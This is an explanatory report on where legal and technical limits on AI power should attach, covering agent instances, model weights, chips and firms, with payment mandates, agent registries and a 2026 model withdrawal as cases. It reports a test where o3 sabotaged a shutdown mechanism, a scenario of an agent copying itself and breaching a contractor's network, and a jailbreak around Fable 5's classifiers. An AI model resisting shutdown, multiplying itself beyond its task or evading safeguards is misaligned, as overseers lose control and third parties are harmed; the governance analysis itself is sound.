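# Where limits on AI power should attach: agents, weights, hardware or human principals

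## The four places a limit can attach, and what a limit is

A limit on AI power is a rule or technical control that restricts what an AI system can do, how much of it the system can do, or on what terms. Since 2024, the European Union and several US states have passed such rules for the most capable systems, and lawyers and engineers have proposed many more. The thing a limit applies to is its *attachment point*. The four main candidates are a single running copy of an AI system, the file of numbers that all its copies share, the chips the system runs on, and the people or companies in charge of it.

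### One agent, from chips to customer

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that accepts fairly general instructions, makes a plan and carries it out by itself with tools. For example, a furniture retailer might ask an agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent might send emails, sign a contract or run computer code to do so.

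The agent depends on specialised chips. A *compute provider*, typically a cloud company, installs them in data centres and rents them out, though some AI companies own theirs. Whoever controls the chips can decide which jobs run on them.

A *developer* uses a large number of these chips for a training run. A learning algorithm processes a huge body of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers by trial and error until the system gets good at a task such as predicting the next word, so no programmer writes the system's rules by hand. The unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of operations that go into producing a model. It is a count, unlike FLOP per second, which is a speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the pace of a modern AI processor,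 would need about 3,000 years to reach 10^26, the figure in California's law. Forty thousand such chips at full speed would need about a month.

The training run produces a set of *weights*, the numbers that define the model, saved as a file. Anyone who has the file can run as many copies of the model as their hardware allows. Many developers keep the file on servers they control and sell access to the model. Others publish it as *open weights*. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take the file back.

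Running a model also takes computation, called *inference compute*. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 did reliably better on many tasks when it had more time to think. So what a system can do depends on how much computation is used to run it, as well as on how much was used to make it.

Once the model is running, the retailer's agent exists as an *instance*. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to one user and one context window, the text the model has in view, so an instance is roughly one chat session. The paper compares this to the way a tail number identifies a particular Boeing 747, which has its own maintenance history but shares a design with every other 747. Under the paper's definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance.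 *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) adds the system's memory and state to the definition, and treats any sub-agent that an agent starts as a separate instance with a traceable link to its parent. These additions matter because the retailer's agent may work for weeks, remember what it has done and carry its own passwords. An *agent instance*, then, is one running copy that pursues a task with its own context, tools and credentials.

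The last two parties in the chain are the deployer and the principal. If a software firm built the purchasing tool on top of the developer's model, that firm is the *deployer*. The retailer is the agent's *principal*, the party on whose behalf it acts and who can direct or stop it. The meaning of "deployer" varies between texts. Chan and colleagues use it for an organisation that runs AI systems for users. In EU law, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it covers any organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, which would include the retailer. EU law uses "provider" for what most people would call the developer. If the retailer downloads open weights and runs them on its own machines, it does the deployer's work itself, and the developer may never learn that the agent exists.

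An invented limit for each attachment point shows how different they are in practice:

| Attachment point | Who controls it in the example | A limit on it might read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent instance | The software firm that runs it and the retailer that directs it | This agent may spend at most $50,000 and must stop after a week |
| Weights | The developer, until it publishes them | Nobody may pass this file to a third party |
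| Hardware | The compute provider | These chips may not run a job above a certain size without a permit |
| Person or firm | Its own management | This company must publish a safety plan and follow it |

### What a rule measures, what it limits and whom it binds

Debates about AI law often treat three separate choices as one. A rule has a *trigger*, the measured property that brings it into force; an attachment point; and a *bound party*, the person or firm that must comply and that a regulator or court can penalise.

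California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies mainly on the basis of how much computation went into training a model, but its duties concern a company's conduct. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, also exceeds $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't require anyone to change a model's weights, and it places no duty on the retailer.

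In that law the attachment point and the bound party are the same company, but they can differ. Hadfield and two co-authors proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them in the country. The trigger would have been size, with the threshold initially set just above the largest model then available. The restriction would have attached to the individual model, since nobody could lawfully sell or buy access to it without a valid registration. It would have bound both sellers and commercial customers, since customers too would have faced penalties for failing to check that a model was registered.

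Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly distinguish a law's trigger from its substance. They would prefer both to concern the company, and their sample trigger is $1 billion a year of spending on AI research and development. But they describe a hybrid in which training compute triggers duties that cover the whole company, including its defences against sabotage by insiders. California enacted something close to that hybrid less than three months after they published.

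Many criticisms of AI law apply to only one of the three choices. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, explains that legislators like training compute as a trigger because it tends to rise with capability and is relatively easy to define and measure. Someone who thinks compute is a poor guide to danger has a reason to measure something else, but that doesn't yet show that the law should bind anyone else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act regulates models and systems, while responsibility for what an agent does is spread over many parties, a problem that changing the compute threshold would not solve.

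For now the bound party is always a human or an organisation, since an AI system has no legal standing and no money of its own to lose. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose changing this with a new type of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. Hadfield thinks it quite possible that agents will eventually need to be able to sue and be sued, but neither idea is law.

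### Caps, thresholds, licences and liability

"Limit" suggests a ceiling, and most rules that go by the name contain none.

A *cap* is a ceiling on a quantity. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a fairly pure example. An outside authority would issue a signed licence that names a model, a budget, a period of validity and a policy. A control layer on the chip would keep the budget at or below a maximum, whatever the licence said. The budget has to be in a unit that the chip can meter, such as FLOP, running time or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The chip can't meter harm, so people outside the machine would still have to judge whether the agent has done any. The scheme is a design on paper, and deployers would have to opt in.

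By contrast, a developer may lawfully cross a *threshold*, but doing so triggers duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's upper tier, *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must then notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure (European Commission, *General FAQ*). A company that trained with a hundred times as much compute would face the duties of that tier, but the Act sets no compute ceiling to stop it.

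A *licence* requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, distinguished licensing from milder tools such as safety standards, registration and reporting. It suggested that governments might license the deployment of the most advanced models, and perhaps their development. The usual model for strict licensing is nuclear power, where each site needs a licence and is inspected continuously. Hadfield's registry would fall between a reporting duty and a licence. Developers would only have to disclose facts, not pass a test, but the government could halt sales of a model by suspending its registration.

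*Liability* takes effect last. The company acts as it sees fit, and a court later decides whether it must pay or change its ways. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI after a series of alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents, including the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The paper also treats it as an open question whether the law should go further and make whoever deploys an agent strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even without fault.

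Most current law aimed specifically at the most capable models is of the threshold type, including the EU's upper tier and SB 53. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts three US states with statutes about developers' safety frameworks. ARI objects that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The group campaigns for stricter federal rules, but its objection fits SB 53 fairly well, because each company writes the framework that it must then obey.

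True caps are rare. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 sets an amount of computation above which training is illegal. The AI Act bans certain practices, but banning a use does not limit how powerful a system can be. The US federal government has moved towards something like licensing without a licensing statute. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified.

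### Why the choice is harder for AI than for people or companies

The law has long limited people and companies, which are convenient targets because they remain easy to locate. A person has one body, and a company has a register entry with an address and a named agent who accepts legal papers on its behalf. Setting up a second company takes some paperwork and a fee, and raising a second person takes decades.

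Starting a second copy of an AI agent takes a command. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's door because one of the agents routed traffic through a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and it is hard to say even how many actors took part. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance is "millions of times" easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. Nobody measured that figure, but the gap is plainly enormous.

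What counts as a copy is also a matter of choice. Someone can duplicate the weights alone, the weights with the deployer's standing instructions, or both with everything the agent has read and done. In the last case, the new instance starts out identical to the old one in nearly every respect that affects its behaviour, then the two diverge. If the retailer's agent makes ten copies of itself, they might share its $50,000 allowance or receive $50,000 each, and the limit as written does not specify which.

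A limit on the weights avoids that puzzle but raises another. All copies share the weights, so the limit reaches every copy, including the great majority that are drafting letters or checking invoices. Arbel and colleagues find the same uncertainty in SB 53, which lists a model's evasion of its developer's control among the catastrophic risks but gives no guidance on how to attribute an evasion when one model is running as millions of instances.

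Any attachment point therefore raises three questions. Once the system has been copied, does the limit still hold for each copy and for all the copies combined? Can anyone, especially someone other than the bound party, measure the quantity the rule depends on? And if a person or firm breaks the rule, can an authority find out in time and make them stop or pay?

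## The case for limiting each agent

The case for limiting each running agent comes from the computer security principle of *least privilege*, which says that a program should have only the access its job requires. The furniture retailer's purchasing agent needs to email suppliers and spend up to $50,000, but it doesn't need access to the payroll system. If a supplier's website tricks the agent, or the agent misreads its instructions, it can do little damage beyond the systems and money it has access to.

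We can't tell where to draw that line from the model alone. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently, so they may deserve different treatment.

Arbel and colleagues also want more of the control to sit outside the agent. They compare training a model to follow instructions to sending a driver on a course, and external controls to speed cameras and roundabouts, which work on bad drivers too. A bank, for example, can cancel an agent's card without the agent's agreement. AI developers can't yet guarantee that training has worked. Arbel and colleagues cite a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

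Cancelling a purchasing agent's payment card also leaves the developer's other customers unaffected. Withdrawing the whole model because that one agent has gone wrong would interrupt service for all of them, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

### What happens when an agent reaches a limit

For the retailer's agent, the main limits would work roughly like this:

| Limit | Who sets it | Where the check happens | What happens at the limit |
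| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens, running time or compute | The deployer, or the retailer through a setting | The software that passes the agent's requests to the model | The agent stops, or waits for a person to approve more |
| Spending | The retailer | The payment company, and sometimes the seller | The payment fails |
| Credentials and tools | The retailer and whoever runs each service | The service, every time the agent uses it | The service refuses the request |
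| Starting sub-agents | The deployer | The software that launches agents | No further agent starts |
| Registration | A registry, under public or industry rules | Whoever deals with the agent | The other party turns the agent away |

A quota on tokens or running time is the simplest of these. The software between the agent and the model can count tokens and stop the agent at a set limit. Counting tokens on the chip is harder because, as Chan and colleagues note, a provider may process requests from several instances together on the same hardware. A quota works well for stopping an agent stuck in a loop, but much less well for preventing harm that takes few tokens and little time, such as accepting a ruinous contract in one short email.

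Stopping an agent halfway can also do damage, for example if it has ordered timber but not the lorry to deliver it. Chan and colleagues therefore propose *oversight layers*. One part of a layer monitors the agent to detect when someone should step in, and the other lets that person reject an action or supply missing information.

Credentials also help enforce least privilege. A *credential* is whatever an agent presents to show that it may act, such as a password or a digital key. A narrow one might let the purchasing agent read and answer supplier emails but not delete them. But each service sees only its own part of what the agent does. Under OAuth, a common standard that lets a user give one program access to an account elsewhere, each access token works for a single service. The email company sees the emails and the bank sees the payments, but neither can tell from its own token that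 one agent did both.

Sub-agents make this worse. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose developer advertises that it can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents. A deployer can easily cap the number, but deciding what each one may do is harder. The natural rule is that an agent can delegate only part of the authority it already has. The AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose follows this rule. Its top AI manager holds a digital certificate and can grant narrow permissions to the AIs below it.

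### How a spending mandate works

Payment companies have built some of the most detailed limits on agents, perhaps because they have long experience of strangers spending other people's money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification that Google started, relies on *mandates*, which are signed digital statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. If the retailer is at the screen, it approves the finished order. If the agent is going to shop alone, there are more steps:

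1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate, which contains constraints and no particular purchase. The options in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a list of permitted payees, a range for each payment, a range of dates and a total budget.
2. The retailer reads the mandate and signs it on a screen that runs without a language model. The mandate includes the agent's cryptographic key, so a program without that key can't use it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish.
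3. The agent finds its timber, assembles an order and signs a "closed" mandate for exactly that order.
4. The seller checks the order against the retailer's constraints, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. Both must use conventional, predictable code, so the agent can't talk its way past them.
5. If a constraint fails, the agent gets back a receipt with an error message, and the purchase does not go ahead.

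A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment. Suppose the retailer allows payments of up to $10,000 and a budget of $50,000. Ten orders of $9,000 would each be within the payment limit but together exceed the budget, so somebody has to keep a running total. AP2 also forbids a shopping agent to use an open mandate for another order until it has received a rejection of the previous one. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the same document treats the agent as a potential attacker. A prudent payment company would therefore keep its own record. The current version does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so the sub-agent problem remains.

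The payment platform Dakota faced another form of the same problem. Unless a mandate on its system has an overall ceiling, each payee on the list has a separate budget, so adding a payee would raise the total the agent can spend without anyone having approved a larger amount. Dakota therefore lets people add a payee only if the mandate also caps the total amount or number of payments in a given period. They can always remove a payee.

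Card networks also act as gatekeepers for shopping agents. Visa requires a company that offers one to register it with the Visa Agent Registry Service, so that Visa can check the agent's signature whenever the agent asks for payment details. The agent gets a substitute for the card number, and the cardholder approves purchases with a *passkey*, a login tied to their device. If the passkey setup fails, the agent can't create a purchase instruction unless Visa has approved an exception.

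Customers can state a spending limit in plain words. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) gives the example of a customer who wants black running shoes for no more than $150. The agent then retrieves credentials that, according to Visa, are for a specific amount and merchant. This limit fits the task far more closely than a rule about the model could. But the registration belongs to a company and its branded agent, which may be running as thousands of instances.

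All of this depends on contracts and technical standards. Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Identifying and registering agents

Outside a single payment network, a limit on an agent is hard to apply if nobody can tell which agent they are dealing with. In a 2024 paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance a unique identifier, with information attached about who runs it, what incidents it has been involved in, and which instance started it. If an agent splits a harmful job among helpers, an investigator could use this information to trace the helpers back to the original agent.

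An ID is useful only if it is hard to fake. The paper considers attackers who alter an ID on its way to the other party, forge a new one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures largely prevent the first two attacks. Preventing the third requires a reliable way to tie the ID to what the agent sends, and the paper suggests drawing on existing standards for tracing the origin of digital content. It recommends starting small. For instance, a payment service might slow down agents that show no ID but still let them in.

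Hadfield wants agents to have durable, traceable entries in a public register, as companies do, so that people know whom to sue when an agent breaks a contract. As in Hadfield's model registry, anyone dealing with an agent would have to check that its registration is valid. Revoking the registration would work as an off-switch because, even if the agent kept running, it would soon have nobody to trade with.

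A more detailed design came out of a workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and elsewhere. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) compare it to a licence plate. Each agent would carry an identifier that reveals little by itself, and a registry would record the person or company behind it. A separate profile would list the models the agent uses, what it may do and who authorised it. Checks would be stricter when more is at stake, much as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. The proposal is partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, because investigators could trace the agents involved to OpenAI but the next attacker may hide better.

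The workshop's version needs no new law because checking the registry is optional. That makes it easier to start but much less able to stop an agent, since a supplier that never checks won't notice that the agent has lost its registration. Hadfield's paper argues for a public scheme because private ones can manage relations only among their members.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes inducements for deployers to register their agents. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier, a middle tier would bring legal protections, and the top tier would require a surety bond, a guarantee that money is available if the agent fails to meet its obligations. It is unclear whether many deployers would volunteer.

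Someone also has to vouch for the profile's contents. Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. An agent's list of permitted tools can at least be checked, but a certificate of good behaviour would be much harder to back up.

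### A working precedent from the stock market

US stock markets have limited automated traders in roughly this way since 2011. Only brokers can be members of an exchange, but by 2010 many let customers' algorithms send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, in some cases with no checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, cited an estimate that this unchecked, or "naked", access accounted for 38% of average daily trading volume.

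The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each worth $6,000 (300 shares at $20). If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A human supervisor who reads a report at the end of the day could do little about those orders.

The regulation, Rule 15c3-5, makes the broker check every order before it reaches the exchange. The broker sets a credit or capital threshold for each customer, and its system must reject any order that would exceed the threshold, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks, so it can't rely on a customer's promise to be careful. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule. The SEC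 lets the broker choose the specific limits.

This is a good precedent because the threshold applies "in the aggregate for each customer". The rule works the same way whether a hedge fund runs one algorithm or five hundred, and nobody has to measure how clever the algorithms are.

It does need policing. The *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists failures it still finds. Some firms set thresholds that are unreasonable for their business. Others run separate controls without checking a customer's activity across all of them, or lack procedures to ensure that temporary increases are reversed. FINRA recommends "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, and also describes "soft" ones, where staff review the order and record why they released it. Deployers of AI agents could use both kinds of block.

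How far the precedent carries over depends on the action. Stock orders and card payments have to pass through an intermediary, such as a broker, and each has a value that software can add up. But an email or a deleted database has no price, so there is nothing obvious to add up. Even limits on payments can be avoided. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting agents' access to payment systems, but warn that overly strict rules could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which lack an identity layer and reversible transactions.

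### What counts as one agent

The objection specific to this approach is that "one agent" has no settled boundary. If the limit applies to a context window, the agent may get a new allowance whenever its software opens a fresh window, although the retailer would say the same agent is still working. Applying the limit to a computer process is also difficult because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, a single conversation can jump between chips in different parts of the world. A limit on each task invites arguments about wording, since finding timber and finding oak could be one task or two. A limit on each team requires deciding whether the team includes helpers built on another company's model.

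Another difficulty is that the purchasing agent might receive new weights, instructions and memories over the course of a year. There is no agreed test for when it has become a different agent.

The stakes are high for Arbel and colleagues because they want the law to deter agents directly. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom the law can't tell apart. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) gives an AI example: "Punishing Claude to deter Qwen would do no good." If the twins share a goal and don't mind which of them achieves it, punishing one leaves the other free to pursue it. So to deter AI agents, a legal system has to sort them by their goals, which researchers can't reliably read from the weights.

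A spending limit, however, can work without deterring anybody, because it applies to the credential. Once the $50,000 is spent, the payment company can refuse the next request, whether it comes from the original agent, a helper or a fresh copy using the same account, without knowing which of them sent it or why. Visa already takes a similar approach. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* describes payment tokens that a company can bind to an agent and restrict with spending controls. This requires solving the easier half of the identity problem, which is connecting an action to the human or company behind it. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity.

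The reply is a strong one wherever an agent needs someone else's system, whether to pay, to rent computing power or to log in.

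## The case for limiting what may be done with a set of weights

If a model can find unknown flaws in banking software, every agent that runs on it starts with that ability, including an agent that buys timber for a retailer. A payment company can stop that agent from overspending, but it can't stop the model from explaining how to break into a bank. A developer or a government can decide once, for the whole model, whether to let people use it.

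All copies of a model have the same weights, so testing one copy reveals a lot about the rest. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic launched two versions of one model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It tested Mythos 5 for deception and for willingness to help with misuse, and concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. Copies also share flaws, so a prompt that tricks one copy into misbehaving will probably work on a million others.

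A developer can also switch off a model without settling what counts as one agent. However, it can switch off only the copies it runs, because it loses control of any weights it publishes (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

### The forms a limit can take

| Limit | What it means | Where it stood in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before release | Outsiders can't use the model until an authority agrees | US federal review is formally voluntary |
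| Staged access | Selected users get the model, or its riskier abilities, first | Company practice, sometimes at the US government's request |
| Internal use only | Only the developer's staff may use the model | A developer's own choice |
| Ceiling on total use | All copies together may do only so much work, or only so many may run at once | Apparently neither law nor company policy |
| Withdrawal from service | The developer must switch the model off | The US government forced one withdrawal, in June 2026 |
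| Security rules for the file | Only certain people may open, copy or move the weights | EU law requires cybersecurity for the top tier of models; the US review reportedly has storage rules |

Keeping a model in-house prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the developer's own staff and agents can still do damage with it. ARI cites evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous levels of ability before the public gets access to any of them. Its blueprint therefore counts internal use as deployment and applies the same safety standards to it.

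A ceiling on total use would come closest to a cap on AI power, yet no government or leading developer appears to have proposed one. One argument for a ceiling is that approval depends mostly on what one copy of a model can do, but ten thousand copies of a model that is merely a competent hacker could attack far more targets than one. Tokens would be easier to count than simultaneous copies, because developers already count them for billing. Anthropic, for example, charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for both of its June models.

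Customers already face usage limits, but these serve a different purpose from a safety cap. For a few days after Fable 5 went back on sale in July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After that, they had to buy credits. Anthropic was rationing scarce computing capacity, and anyone willing to pay could have more. A regulator could use the same meters for a safety cap, but it would have to set the limit, and nobody has shown how many tokens a year are too many. The chip licences proposed in *Resourced Authority* could help enforce such a cap, but somebody would still have to add up all the licences for one model.

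### How tested ability decides the safeguards

Companies' safety frameworks mostly use tiers. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, and if the results exceed a certain level, it must add safeguards or hold back the release. ARI wants every framework to state those levels in terms of test results or the model's behaviour, so outsiders can check whether the company acted when it should have.

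In April 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to pose a significant risk. It gave access only to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to release models of that ability widely once it had strong enough safeguards. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models in the tier called "Mythos-class" for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks, and says it will do the same for future models of similar or greater ability.

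By June the company thought its safeguards were ready. It released Fable 5 to the general public with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a question about hacking, for example, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted. It also planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the hacking ones, for selected biologists.

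The biology safeguards also followed from a test. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the way a virus used in gene therapy assembles its outer shell. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although the company had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons and was no longer certain that this was enough, so it had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

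So the weights' ability decides the tier, but many of the safeguards are outside the weights. This lets a developer sell the same model on different terms. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch to the weaker model. But the whole arrangement depends on the classifiers. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

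The developer also chooses the tests and the tiers, and can change both. ARI complains that companies can revise their safety commitments at will. Under ARI's blueprint, a federal regulator would set minimum standards and could never let safety fall below the level of the previous review.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government had been moving towards testing models before release for some months. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security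 Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise a mandatory licence.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

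The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

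The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the withdrawal took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

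On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models came back the next day, although Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

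The episode is good evidence that a limit on a model can work fast, since one letter to one company stopped every copy almost at once. But the withdrawal was a very blunt response to this fault. The reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic describes repairing a classifier but doesn't mention changing the weights. For two weeks, people who were using Mythos 5 to defend critical systems lost access to it too, although it had been running without those hacking safeguards all along.

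### Whether the government had the power

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national.

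Mayer Brown identifies two other new features of the June letter. The letter seems to have treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier export rule, issued in January 2025 and never enforced by the Trump administration, covered model weights. It also treated remote use of the model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none.

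The difference affects where a limit should attach, because a rule about moving the weights does nothing if the file stays on a server in the United States and foreigners send it questions. The June letter closed that gap, but on legal grounds that may not survive a challenge. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn it. The department's process was also thin. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the letter and that none needed to.

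### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model to only a small group of partners on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after June no developer could treat such a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of the Center, reached much the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Both are probably right about the practical effect, but a developer can still legally refuse to take part, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme that no statute authorized.

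The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it based on accounts from people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

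The framework leaves out open models. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for limiting weights, because a single decision can affect every copy of an open model only before the model is published.

Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process. ARI's blueprint describes such a process. Senior officials could order a developer to stop work on a model or recall it, with immediate effect. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If that rule had applied in June, the government would have had to go to court by the evening of Monday 15 June. Any licensing scheme might also face a free speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether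 weights are speech but recommends building in protections anyway.

A statute would also need a standard for how bad a flaw must be to justify a recall. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. But the companies would be writing the scale for their own products, so a government would have good reason to want its own.

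### Tools, memory and time to think

Even a careful approval can go out of date without any change to the weights. A model can do more when someone gives it tools, a way to store notes, or *scaffolding* (software that breaks a task into steps and feeds the results back to the model). More computation at the time of use also helps, as OpenAI's o1 showed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques that improve a model without expensive retraining. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

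A regulator can respond by testing the model with the best tools available, leaving a margin for better ones, and testing again after release. The weights also affect how much a tool helps. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while they played the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also finished a Pokémon game using only images of the screen, though earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra software. It therefore makes sense to put the strictest limits on the most capable weights.

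But nobody can test a model with a tool that doesn't exist yet. The reply is much stronger for a developer that keeps its weights, because the developer can run new tests, limit how long the model may reason, or withdraw the model.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further, usually on a much smaller set of data. A hospital might do it to make a model better at reading medical notes. According to Williams and colleagues, it typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and it can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests while leaving most of its abilities intact. This can happen by accident, since one study they describe found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened models' safety training. By 2025 Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions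 of others.

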